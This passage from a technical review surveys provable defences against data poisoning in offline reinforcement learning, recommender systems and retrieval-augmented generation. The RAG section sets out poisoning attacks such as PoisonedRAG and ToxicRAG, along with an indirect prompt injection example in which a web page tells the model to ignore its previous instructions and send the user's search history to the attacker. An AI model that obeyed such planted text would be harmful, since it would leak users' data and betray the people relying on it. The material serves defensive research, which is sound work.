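Liu and colleagues get a reward bound without any search. They use the same differentially private training as for single actions.

Suppose the total reward always lies between 0 and some maximum b. The average reward J is the sum, over all thresholds t from 0 to b, of the probability that the reward exceeds t. (Strictly, it is an integral.) As in the federated certificates, an attack can lower a probability p to no less than e^(−ε)(p − δ). Adding up over all thresholds gives

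average reward after the attack ≥ e^(−ε)(J − bδ)

Here ε and δ describe the privacy guarantee for the whole group of poisoned trajectories, so they grow with the size of the attack. If δ is negligible, an ε of 0.1 guarantees 90% of the clean reward, and an ε of 0.69 guarantees half.

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that keeps a more accurate account of privacy loss over many training steps. It has an order α, a number above 1 that the defender can choose, and the bound simplifies to

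average reward after the attack ≥ e^(−ε) · J · (J/b)^(1/(α−1))

The last factor is a penalty for policies that earn well below the maximum. It is about 0.93 when J is half of b and α = 11. This version gave better bounds than the ordinary one in every setting tested. If rewards can be negative, the certificate bounds gains and losses separately, shrinking the gains and enlarging the losses.

The defender has to estimate J. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies, had each play ten games, and used a standard inequality to bound how far the true distribution of rewards could be from the 500 results. At their 99.9% confidence level, this lowers the estimate of J by up to about 9% of b. However, the inequality assumes independent samples, and the ten games played by one policy all depend on the same training run. If only the 50 policies count as independent, the deduction rises to about 28% of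 b. A defender who wanted to rely on the guarantee would do better to train more policies than to play more games with the same ones.

### Seven per cent against 0.008 per cent

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the reward on Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. On Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference because Liu and colleagues' logs are much smaller. In their Freeway log, 7.17% is about 70 trajectories, which is seven times COPA's ten, although the percentages differ by a factor of nine hundred. For Breakout, the limits are about 75 trajectories for Liu and colleagues and 16 for COPA. COPA's limit depends on how many parts the defender makes, whatever the size of the log, so adding trajectories without adding parts lowers its percentage.

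Seven times is still a large improvement, and Liu and colleagues' guarantee applies to more situations. It covers games with chance events, needs no limit on game length, and allows continuous actions. They put the default lengths at 2,000 steps for Freeway and 600 for Breakout, compared with the 400 and 75 that COPA certified. They tested continuous actions on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, where ordinary training earned an average reward of 96.5. Noise levels of 1, 2 and 3 reduced it to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4.

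Liu and colleagues found that DQN consistently had higher reward certificates than C51, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' result. They attribute this to DQN performing better under noisy training. The best learning algorithm evidently depends on the kind of certificate.

Their method can also count poisoned steps instead of poisoned trajectories, for attackers who edit the finished log. For the same guaranteed reward, it tolerates about ten times as many poisoned steps as poisoned trajectories. But a trajectory has around 1,000 steps, so the trajectory version allows far more of the data to change. The trajectory version also covers single-step edits, because changing r steps affects at most r trajectories. For single actions on Breakout, the step version adds almost nothing, with an average certified level of 17.7 steps compared with 16.9 trajectories at the highest noise level. On Freeway,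 the levels were 160 steps and 102 trajectories, and 102 trajectories contain about 210,000 steps.

### One run or an average

The two reward bounds answer different questions:

| | COPA | Noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of corruption | Trajectory | Trajectory or single step |
| Replacing a unit counts as | 2 | 1 |
| Thing certified | Total reward of one run from a known start | Average total reward |
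| Environment | Deterministic, with a simulator | Any with bounded reward |
| Actions | A short list | A list or continuous |
| Chance that the bound is wrong | None | 0.1% |

COPA's bound applies to the deployed policy. The noisy-training bound is an average over all the policies that training might have produced and over chance events in the environment. An operator who trains and deploys one policy gets no guarantee for that policy, which could be one of the bad ones. Picking a policy at random for each episode would bring practice closer to the theorem, but individual episodes could still go badly.

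Both bounds apply to a log that is clean now but may be poisoned later. If the log is already poisoned, the operator can measure the deployed policy's reward by running it, but also needs to know what reward a clean log would have given. COPA's tree gives an upper bound on that reward if the attack was no larger than the size searched, because the clean policy's run is then one of the runs in the tree and its reward is at most that of the best leaf. The gap between the best leaf and the measured reward therefore limits how much reward the poisoning could have removed. Noisy training has a matching upper bound on the average reward. Neither paper reports this use.

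### Other guarantees and newer attacks

Other guarantees for learning from corrupted logs bound the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one. Liu and colleagues object that nobody can compute the best policy in practice, so these bounds don't give operators a usable number. Wu and colleagues cite a proof in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) that offline learning is harder to protect than online learning, at least in simplified environments with a linear structure.

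Newer attacks exploit the sequence of decisions. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that analysing single steps is unsuitable when decisions are linked. They measure how well a log covers the sequences that a policy would follow, and their attack reduces that coverage. COPA's certificates also apply to this attack if it changes few enough trajectories, since the proof doesn't depend on what the attacker writes into them. Coverage is also a concern for the defence, because splitting a log into 50 parts leaves each subpolicy with far fewer sequences to learn from.

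All these certificates assume that the attacker finishes before training starts. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, an attacker can watch it and adjust the attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) bounds the damage such an attacker can do to learners protected by added noise or by regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameters. So far the method covers only estimating an average and classifying with a linear model, both much simpler than learning a policy.

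*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training without partitioning the data or adding special noise. Its certificates are sound and complete, meaning that the method certifies a prediction if and only if no allowed attack could change it. An equivalent for the total reward would have to model the environment as well as the training, because the reward depends on the state each action leads to.

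COPA's theorems should also apply to imitation learning, where an agent copies recorded behaviour and ignores rewards. Their only condition on the learning algorithm is that each subpolicy depends only on its own part of the log. Learning from human preferences, where people compare pairs of outputs, would be harder to certify this way. The natural unit of corruption would be the person giving the judgements, and people are easy to hash into groups. But if the output is a paragraph of text, 50 subpolicies will almost never write the same one, so there are no matching votes to count. A bound on the average reward doesn't need matching outputs, although the judge that assigns the reward would have to be unpoisoned.

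## Recommender systems: certifying part of a recommended list (2023)

A classifier gives one answer for each input, but a recommender system gives each user a list, such as ten films. The user may hardly notice if an attack replaces one film, but the list is worthless if it replaces all ten. A useful guarantee therefore has to specify how many items stay on the list after an attack.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first guarantee of this kind against poisoned training data. It extends the bagging certificate from classifiers to recommended lists. Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong worked on both certificates.

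### Ratings, lists and fake users

A recommender learns from a rating matrix, which has a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds the score the user gave the item, or zero if the user hasn't rated it. The algorithm uses these scores to predict which unrated items each user would like and recommends the top N.

Anyone can open an account and rate items, so an attacker can add rows to the matrix. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with four genuine users, one fake user and lists of a single item:

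| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Recommended before the attack | Recommended after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | – | – | Item 5 | Item 4 |
| 2 | 4 | – | 5 | – | – | Item 5 | Item 5 |
| 3 | – | – | 5 | 1 | 4 | Item 1 | Item 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | – | – | 4 | Item 3 | Item 3 |
| Fake | – | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | | |

The fake user changes the recommendations for users 1 and 3 without touching anyone else's ratings.

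An untargeted attack tries to make everyone's recommendations worse. Other attacks promote a particular item, such as the attacker's own product. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) describes two simple ways to promote an item. Fake users rate it along with randomly selected items in a random attack, or along with popular items in a bandwagon attack. Attacks developed after these two compute the most damaging ratings for a given algorithm. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) did this for recommenders that represent users and items as a network, and its attack also worked when the attacker didn't know which algorithm the platform used.

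Most defences either try to detect fake users or train the recommender to tolerate them, and attackers respond to both kinds with new attacks. For example, *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) introduced an attack that promoted items even against a recommender with built-in fraud detection, and then proposed a new defence against that attack. Jia and colleagues wanted a proof that would end this cycle for untargeted attacks.

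### Why a classifier's certificate fits badly

If the base models voted on whole lists, with each list treated as a class, almost no votes would match, because two models choosing ten films from 1,682 will rarely pick the same ten. The certificate would also fail as soon as one item changed.

Voting on items and certifying an overlap makes more sense. Given a set of items that suit a user, such as those the user is known to like, a recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for that user if at least r of these items are still in the recommended list after an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings they give. Jia and colleagues call r the certified intersection size.

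The defender can choose any set of items. If the set is the list recommended before the attack, r is the number of those recommendations guaranteed to remain. If it consists of items the user liked but the recommender didn't see in training, r gives a lower bound on the quality of the list.

### PORE's algorithm

PORE has four steps:

1. Draw s users at random and keep only their rows of the matrix.
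2. Train a base recommender on these rows with any algorithm, and have it recommend N′ items to each of the s users. It recommends nothing to anyone else.
3. Repeat this T times.
4. For each user, count how often the base recommenders named each item, and recommend the N items with the highest counts.

The random subsets overlap, so this is subsampling, not partitioning. A partition would work badly with base recommenders that serve only the users they were trained on, because each user would be in only one part and so get a single vote. An algorithm that can score items for any user from that user's own ratings could avoid this, since the recommender trained on each part could then vote for every user.

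In the small example, Jia and colleagues draw four pairs of users from the poisoned matrix. Three pairs contain only genuine users, and the fourth contains user 3 and the fake user. The fourth pair's base recommender recommends item 2 to user 3, but two others recommend item 1. Item 1 therefore wins the vote, and every genuine user gets the same recommendation as before the attack.

Like the bagging certificate, PORE allows randomness in training the base models, so it doesn't need fixed seeds. An operator could even choose the algorithm for each subset at random.

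### What fake users can change

Let n be the number of genuine users and n′ = n + e the number after the attack. For one genuine user, let p(i) be the probability that a base recommender trained on a random subset of s users recommends item i. Jia and colleagues call this the item probability. It can't exceed s/n, because only that share of the subsets includes the user.

As with fake accounts in FLCert-P, the share of subsets that contain only genuine users after the attack is

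τ = C(n, s) / C(n′, s)

These subsets produce the same votes as before, so a suitable item i keeps a probability of at least τ·p(i).

A rival item j can also gain votes from subsets that contain both the user and at least one fake user. The user is in a share s/n′ of all subsets, and in a share τ·s/n there is no fake user, so j's probability is at most

τ·p(j) + s/n′ − τ·s/n

Jia and colleagues prove these bounds with a variant of the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics. In its standard form, the lemma identifies which yes-or-no rule, among all those with a given probability of a yes under one distribution, has the highest or lowest probability of a yes under another. Here the rule is "the base recommender names this item", and the two distributions are random subsets of users before and after the attack. Subsets containing only genuine users are all equally likely before the attack and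 all equally likely after it, so it doesn't matter which of them led to a vote for the item. Subsets containing a fake user could not be drawn before the attack, and in the worst case they all produce a vote for the rival.

Dividing both bounds by τ shows that item i stays ahead of item j if

p(i) > p(j) + σ, where σ = (s/n′)/τ − s/n

The correction σ measures how much of a lead the attacker can overcome. It grows with the number of fake users and the size of the subsets.

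### Comparing several rivals at once

Certifying a list requires comparing more than two items. If fewer than r suitable items remain in the list of N, then it contains at least N − r + 1 unsuitable items, each with at least as many votes as the r-th best suitable item. To rule this out, the defender only has to show that the attacker can't make that many unsuitable items match or overtake the r-th best suitable item at once.

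Each base recommender names only N′ items, so the attacker has to divide the corrupted votes among the rivals. Jia and colleagues' variant of the lemma covers several items together and limits the sum of their probabilities. Since the weakest of c rivals can't be above their average, at least r suitable items stay in the list if

p(r-th best suitable item) > (sum of p over c rivals + N′·σ) / c

for at least one c between 1 and N − r + 1. The sum runs over the c weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest rivals. Jia and colleagues also allow the simpler comparison with a single rival, which can be better when N′ is large, and use whichever condition is easier to meet.

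As r increases, the left side gets smaller and the right side gets larger, so the algorithm can find the largest valid r by binary search.

As in FLCert-P, there are too many subsets to train on all of them, so Jia and colleagues estimate the item probabilities from T base recommenders with Clopper-Pearson bounds. They use lower bounds for suitable items and upper bounds for competing items, and they limit the probability that at least one user's certificate is wrong to 0.1%. With 943 users and 1,682 items, each bound may fail with a probability of about six in ten billion.

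### A worked example with 943 users

MovieLens-100k, a standard dataset of film ratings, has 943 users. With subsets of 200, no item's probability can exceed 200/943, or about 0.212. One fake user gives σ = 200/744 − 200/943, or about 0.057, two give 0.129, and three give 0.219. With three or more fake users, σ is therefore above 0.212, and comparing a suitable item with one rival at a time can't certify anything, even if every base recommender that serves the user recommends the same item.

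The joint comparison still works because the attacker has to lift several rivals. Suppose each base recommender names one item, the final list has ten, and the user has three suitable items with probabilities of 0.060, 0.035 and 0.015. Ten rivals have a probability of 0.010 each. Without an attack, all three suitable items are in the list. The r-th best one is certified if its probability exceeds 0.010 + σ/(11 − r):

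| Fake users | σ | Probability the best item needs | Probability the second-best item needs | Suitable items certified | Most that any vote could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.664 | 0.076 | 0.084 | 0 | 2 |

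The third item cannot be certified even against one fake user, since it would need a probability above 0.017. With the single-rival comparison, the best item would need a probability above 0.067 against one fake user, so that method would certify nothing for this user.

The last column assumes the best case for the defender, in which the votes are spread evenly over r suitable items and no rival item gets any. Even then, five fake users reduce the guarantee to three items out of ten, ten reduce it to one, and eleven reduce it to zero.

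Jia and colleagues compare PORE with a direct extension of the bagging certificate, which treats each item as a class and compares it with its strongest rival. They attribute the extension's poor results to considering each item separately. A more basic problem is that the classifier's proof assumes any corrupted subset can vote for the rival, including subsets that don't contain the user. Under that assumption, one fake user can overcome a lead of s/(n + 1 − s), which is always more than s/n, the highest probability an item can have. The extended certificate therefore can't protect any item against even one fake user, whatever the dataset.

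### Quality of the recommendations without an attack

Jia and colleagues ran their main experiments on MovieLens-100k and MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, 3,952 films and about a million ratings. They trained on 75% of each user's ratings and held out the rest for testing. Precision at 10 is the share of a user's ten recommendations that are among the held-out films, and recall at 10 is the share of the held-out films that are among those ten.

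They used two base algorithms. Item-based recommendation (IR) uses ratings to compute how similar items are, and recommends items similar to those the user rated highly. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) learns to rank the items a user has chosen above the others.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Precision, single recommender | Precision, PORE | Recall, single recommender | Recall, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
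| MovieLens-100k | IR | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M | IR | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

Voting reduces accuracy very little here, and for BPR on MovieLens-1M it raises precision by 12%. In the other settings, small training sets usually made the vote less accurate than a single model. The subsets here were fairly large, each containing 300 of the 943 users for MovieLens-100k and 1,000 of the 6,040 for MovieLens-1M.

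However, these subsets are larger than the 200 and 500 users that Jia and colleagues use by default to compute certificates. On MovieLens-100k, no ten-item list could have a guarantee against more than six fake users with subsets of 300, compared with ten fake users with subsets of 200. On MovieLens-1M, the limit is 13 fake users with subsets of 1,000 and 27 with subsets of 500. But they report that precision without an attack varies little with subset size, so the table probably gives a fair picture of the default settings too.

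### Certified precision and recall

Certified precision at 10 is r/10 averaged over the genuine users, with each user's held-out films as the set of suitable items. Certified recall instead divides r by the number of held-out films. Both are lower bounds on the precision and recall after any attack with e fake users.

Jia and colleagues found that, as in the other settings, larger subsets gave better guarantees against a few fake users, but the guarantees fell faster as the number of fake users grew. Letting each base recommender name more items had a similar effect, because each corrupted one could then vote for more competing items. By default, each base recommender names one item. BPR and IR gave similar certified results, except that BPR had higher certified precision on MovieLens-1M.

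The PORE evaluation also included MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, using IR as the base algorithm and subsets of 5,000 users. PORE still gave guarantees, while the extended bagging certificate fell to zero with one fake user, as the formula predicts.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, ran PORE on MovieLens-100k with IR and lists of ten, as a baseline for their own method. They trained on 85% of the ratings instead of 75%:

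| Fake users | Certified precision, PORE | Certified recall, PORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Without an attack, an average list contains two held-out films. The guarantee falls to roughly one film for every two lists with three fake users, about 0.3% of the accounts, and to one for every six or seven lists with ten.

The true loss may be much smaller, since the proof allows for the worst possible base algorithm and ignores good recommendations of films that the user never rated. But a fixed list of ten films picked by an editor would keep its precision against any number of fake users. If that precision were above 0.056, the list would beat PORE's guarantee against three fake users. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues make this comparison.

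### The cost of 100,000 recommenders

Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 base recommenders for each of their two main datasets. On MovieLens-100k, this means processing 20 million rows, about 21,000 times as many as in the full matrix. Training time grows in proportion to both the number of recommenders and the size of the subsets, and IR trains faster than BPR. The recommenders can train in parallel, and the platform can compute its lists in advance instead of running 100,000 models whenever someone opens the app. It has to repeat the training to include new ratings.

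The large number of base recommenders is needed mainly for the certificate, since precision without an attack was about the same with far fewer. The certificate needs more because each user gets votes from only about a fifth of the base recommenders on MovieLens-100k, and the confidence bounds are very strict. If 6% of 100,000 base recommenders recommend an item, the lower bound on its probability is about 0.056. With 1,000 base recommenders and the same confidence settings, the bound falls to about 0.025.

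On MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues used only 1,000 base recommenders because each one took longer to train. Even 1,000 might be impractical for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

The theorem also applies to the list that all possible base recommenders would produce together, whereas the platform's list comes from the T recommenders it has trained. Two items with almost equal probabilities could therefore swap places by chance. Training more base recommenders makes this less likely, but PORE has no rule for abstaining when the order is uncertain, unlike FLCert, which has one for close votes.

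### What PORE's guarantee leaves out

Computing r requires clean ratings. Jia and colleagues suggest that these could be sampled from the clean data distribution, but the operator of an open platform rarely knows which ratings are clean. Starting from ratings that may already be poisoned would require a bound for removing users, and PORE's theorem covers only users that the attacker adds.

The theorem also assumes that genuine users' ratings stay the same. It therefore does not cover an attacker who takes over existing accounts and changes their ratings, although FLCert covers the equivalent attack on clients.

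Jia and colleagues acknowledge that PORE doesn't cover the promotion of a chosen item. Even if nine of the ten items are guaranteed to stay, the attacker may need only the tenth place. In the worked example, one fake user could raise an item that nobody recommended to the equivalent of 0.057, well above the 0.010 that was enough for a place in the list. A certificate against promotion would have to prove an upper limit on the number of genuine users who could be shown the item. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) found that contrastive learning, a popular way to train graph-based recommenders on unlabelled data, makes them more vulnerable to promotion attacks because it spreads the items' internal representations more widely.

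However, PORE assumes a stronger attacker than most platforms face, since each fake user can rate every item. On MovieLens-100k, one fake user could add 1,682 ratings, or 1.7% of the total, whereas genuine users rate 106 films on average. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) limits the number of fake users and the number of ratings from each, because an account that rates too many items is easier to detect. Jia and colleagues suggest such a limit as one way to improve the guarantees.

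### Certified recommenders since 2023

Lai and colleagues' method uses this limit. They treat users and items as points in a network, with a link for each rating. To create each random copy of the network, they remove all of a user's ratings with probability q and each rating with probability d. They train a base recommender on each copy and combine the recommendations by voting, as in PORE.

The certificate depends on how often a copy contains no fake ratings. For e fake users with at most t ratings each, the probability is

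(q + (1 − q)·d^t)^e

If q is 0.9, d is 0.8 and t is 10, the probability that a copy contains no ratings from the ten fake users is about 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the method removed only whole users. The limit on ratings helps noticeably only if the method also deletes most of the individual ratings, which leaves little data for training the base recommenders.

With at most ten ratings per fake user, Lai and colleagues improved on PORE's certified precision at every attack size they list:

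| Fake users | PORE, unlimited ratings per fake user | Lai and colleagues, at most 10 ratings per fake user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

The gain is largest, at 45%, for three fake users. But PORE's figures are for a much stronger attacker, so this comparison doesn't show that the new method is better against the same attack. A platform could enforce the limit by ignoring everything after an account's tenth rating, but that would discard most of the ratings from genuine users. It could instead apply the limit only to new accounts, but the certificate would then cover only recently opened fake accounts.

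Few other certificates for recommenders have appeared, and they cover different attacks. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, describes methods that bound the effect of changes to a single input, such as a user's history, on an already trained model. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) deals with new items, which have no ratings yet, so the recommender must judge them by their content. A seller can exploit this with a misleading cover or title. The method limits how much the cover and title influence the ranking and certifies how much exposure they can gain an item. At the strictest reported limit, the certified maximum gain was 7.5 points, 1.4 times what the strongest attack in the tests achieved. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use fake users.

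For recommenders built on large language models, the published defences are mostly empirical. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that use a language model to look for suspicious data, including one that detects poisoned item titles. In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) clean a user's history by checking which items usually occur together, then vote over the cleaned versions. They test this on three datasets but don't prove a bound.

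PORE's theorem would apply to such systems in principle, since it allows any base algorithm. In practice, few operators could afford to fine-tune thousands of language models on different groups of users. The attacker that Ning and colleagues defend against also inserts items into a genuine user's history, so a certificate would have to count inserted items instead of fake accounts.

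## Retrieval-augmented generation: answering from isolated passages (2024)

In federated learning, offline reinforcement learning and recommender systems, the attacker corrupts data before training. A language model that looks up information can also be attacked long after training. Its knowledge from training is incomplete and soon goes out of date, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for each question and gives the model the results along with the question. Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results, work this way.

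*ToxicRAG* (2026), a paper on attacks, divides a RAG system into a retrieval corpus (the collection of documents), a retriever and a generator. The retriever turns the question and each document into a list of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The generator is a language model that receives the question and the chosen documents in one prompt and writes the answer.

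### What a bad passage can do

Anyone who can add text to the corpus may get it into the prompt. On the open web, an attacker needs only a website that a search engine indexes. Inside a company, an employee could add a misleading file to the knowledge base.

Poisoned text can state false facts. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) took a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts and added five for each target question, all supporting a wrong answer. The system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Rewording the input and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability were not enough to stop the attack. *ToxicRAG* needs only one document per question. The document describes how an earlier answer became outdated and claims that several sources agree on the new one.

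An attacker can also put instructions in the retrieved text, which is known as indirect prompt injection. For example, they could write a web page with instructions for the model to ignore its previous instructions and send them the user's search history.

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so one bad passage can affect everything the model writes. A partition-and-vote defense instead has the same language model answer the question several times without retraining, each time from different passages, and then takes a vote. The vote is the hard part, because free-text answers rarely match word for word.

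### RobustRAG and its attacker

Xiang, Wagner and colleagues (2024) published the first certificate for this setting in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They presented their method, RobustRAG, at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML and later revised the paper, changing some of the algorithms and results.

RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage alone and then combines the answers. The attacker knows exactly how the defence works and can insert up to k′ passages, with any content and at any rank, among the k that the retriever returns. Each inserted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. The attacker can't edit the remaining genuine passages or change their order. In most experiments, k is 10 and k′ is 1.

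The unit of corruption is therefore a passage that reaches the model, so an attack is measured by how many of the attacker's documents the retriever returns for a given question, regardless of how many were added to the corpus.

For a question with a known correct answer, RobustRAG is certified at τ if every answer it could give after an allowed attack scores at least τ. When answers are either right or wrong, τ is 1 or 0, and its average over a test set is the certified accuracy. For longer answers, which a second language model scores out of 100, τ can take intermediate values.

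For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG can take a majority vote because the answers are letters. The vote-margin proof carries over with one change. An inserted passage can push out only the lowest-ranked one, so the certificate counts votes from all but the bottom k′ passages. The attacker can add k′ votes to the runner-up but can't remove any of the winner's counted votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than k′ instead of 2k′.

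Suppose the top nine passages give five votes for A and three for B, and one contains no relevant information. One inserted passage can at most narrow the vote to 5 to 4, so A is certified. An attacker who could rewrite an existing passage could turn a vote for A into one for B, tying the vote at 4 to 4. Certifying against k′ rewritten passages therefore requires a lead of more than 2k′ votes.

### Putting neighbouring passages together

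In the revised version, RobustRAG can also put ω neighbouring passages into each prompt. With ten passages and ω = 2, the model gives five answers, each based on two passages. It can then combine information from the two passages in a prompt, but there are fewer answers to outvote a bad one.

When passages are grouped by rank, inserting one at the top changes every group. Levine and Feizi avoided this problem by hashing, which was necessary for training sets because nobody could check every way the parts might shift. With ten passages, the certification procedure can check every possible shift.

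If six passages are grouped in pairs and an attacker inserts one more, the sixth genuine passage drops out and the inserted one can land in any of six places. Depending on where it lands, the two clean pairs are passages 2–3 and 4–5, 1–2 and 4–5, or 1–2 and 3–4. The certified score is the lowest over these three cases. If the attacker can rewrite any passage, there are more cases, because any of the six may be the one that disappears.

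### Counting keywords instead of answers

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of voting on free-text answers with a question about which females fake their own deaths to avoid unwanted males. Five passages led to the answers "European common frogs", "Some frogs", "Dragonflies", "Female frogs" and "Female frogs". Four of the five answers name frogs, but only two would match in a vote on whole answers.

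RobustRAG's first solution is to vote on words:

1. Have the model answer from each passage alone, or reply "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
2. Discard the "I don't know" replies. Let n be the number of answers left.
3. Extract the informative words from each answer, such as nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. Count how many answers contain each one.
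4. Keep the words and phrases whose count is at least μ = min(α·n, β).
5. Sort them alphabetically and give them to the same model with the question, to write the final answer.

In the example, "frog" appears in four answers and "female frog" in two, which was enough for the final answer "Female frogs".

Each answer adds at most one to a word's count, so repeating a claim within a passage does not raise the count further. A document presented as a summary of many sources, as in *ToxicRAG*, still produces only one answer. Sorting the words alphabetically prevents an attacker from using their order to influence the final prompt.

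β sets the threshold when many passages answer, and α lowers it when few do, since otherwise no words might survive. The revised version uses α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers.

### Kept words, dropped words and words the attacker controls

To compute the certificate, the defender starts from the words in the genuine answers and works out what an attack could do to each. If there are a corrupted answers, they can raise any word's count by at most a, and they can't lower any count. Every word therefore falls into one of three groups:

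- Words with a count of at least μ always stay.
- Words with a count below μ − a never get in.
- The attacker decides about all the others.

With nine genuine answers and one corrupted one, n is 10 and the threshold is min(0.2 × 10, 3) = 2. Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and five answers are "Mount Everest", two are "Everest", one is "K2" and one is "Mauna Kea". Counting only whole names, the possibilities are:

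| Name | Count in the genuine answers | After one corrupted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everest | 7 | Always kept |
| Mount Everest | 5 | Always kept |
| K2 | 1 | Kept if the attacker's answer contains it |
| Mauna Kea | 1 | Kept if the attacker's answer contains it |
| Mount Fuji | 0 | Never kept |

The attacker can't get "Mount Fuji" into the final prompt. It can only add "K2", "Mauna Kea", both or neither. The defender builds the four possible word lists, runs the model on each, and certifies the question if all four answers contain "Everest".

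The corrupted passage could also make the model reply "I don't know", which lowers n to 9 and the threshold to 1.8. The certificate repeats the calculation for every possible number of corrupted answers from 0 to k′. If the attacker controls more than 15 words, there are too many lists to try, and Xiang and colleagues count the question as not certified.

### A gap when few passages answer

The threshold falls as fewer passages produce an answer, and eventually one corrupted answer can reach it alone. Suppose four genuine passages produce "Everest", the other five produce "I don't know", and the corrupted passage produces "Mount Fuji". Then n is 5 and the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1. "Mount Fuji" has a count of 1, so it enters the final prompt with "Everest". The prompt doesn't include the counts, so the model can't use the four-to-one majority for "Everest".

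The published certification procedure does not cover this attack. It builds its word lists only from words in the genuine answers, so in this example it would try the list "Everest", get the correct answer and certify the question. The proof has the same gap. It treats a word as controlled by the attacker if its count is at least μ − a, which is 0 here, so every word qualifies. But the procedure never tries words that no genuine answer contains.

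With α = 0.2 and one corrupted passage, the gap appears whenever four or fewer genuine passages yield an answer. With α = 0.3, the value in the first version, it appears at two or fewer. A simple fix is to refuse to certify any question for which the threshold can fall to the number of corrupted answers. Unless the code behind the experiments already does this, some of the published certificates may be false, and how many depends on how often so few passages yielded an answer.

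An α of 0.2 is too low for larger attacks. With ten passages, the threshold is never above 2, so two corrupted passages that agree on a word can always get it included. Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.5 and β = 5 when they tested up to three corrupted passages in the first version.

### Adding up probabilities word by word

RobustRAG's other solution, secure decoding, needs access to the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG combines these probabilities:

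1. Leave out the passages for which the model is almost certain to reply "I don't know".
2. For each remaining passage, compute the probabilities of the next token, given the question, that passage and the answer so far.
3. Add up the probabilities for each token over all passages.
4. If the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by more than a threshold η, write it. Otherwise write the token that the model would choose without any passage.
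5. Go back to step 2 until the answer is complete.

Passages cannot affect a token that the model chooses without them. Much of a long text consists of such tokens, because the next word is often obvious from the sentence so far. For short answers, where a guess without evidence is more likely to be wrong, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0.

A probability can't exceed 1, so each corrupted passage adds at most 1 to any token's total. Let A and B be the two highest totals from the genuine passages, and let m′ be the number of corrupted answers. There are four cases:

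| Condition | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|
| A − B > η + m′ | Nothing: the leading token always wins |
| η + m′ ≥ A − B > \|η − m′\| | Either the leading token or the token chosen without passages |
| η − m′ ≥ A − B > 0 | Nothing: the token chosen without passages always wins |
| Anything else | Possibly any token, so certification fails |

In the second case, the attacker can push the lead above or below η, but can't give another token a large enough lead. In the third, the genuine lead is so small compared with η that one corrupted passage can't give any token a large enough lead.

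For one corrupted passage, the results for different leads are as follows:

| A − B | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Leading token | Leading token | Leading token |
| 4.0 | Leading token | Leading token | Either |
| 1.5 | Leading token | Either | Token without passages |
| 0.6 | Certification fails | Either | Token without passages |

When η is at least m′, certification can't fail, apart from exact ties. But at each step where either of two tokens is possible, certification has to account for both. Ten such steps can produce 1,024 different texts, and a 500-token biography could have many more than ten.

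For lower values of η, Xiang and colleagues sometimes found more than a thousand possible biographies, too many to score, so they scored 100 chosen at random and took the lowest score. They mark these figures as approximations. The figures are not guarantees, because the true lowest score could be lower.

The first version compared η with the average over the passages that answered, but its certificate multiplied η by all ten passages. With η = 0.4, the certificate assumed that a token needed a lead of 4. If only five genuine passages and a corrupted one answered, a lead of 2.4 was enough, so the certificate could miss texts that the system might write. Adding up the probabilities avoids this mismatch. Short answers were not affected because they used η = 0.

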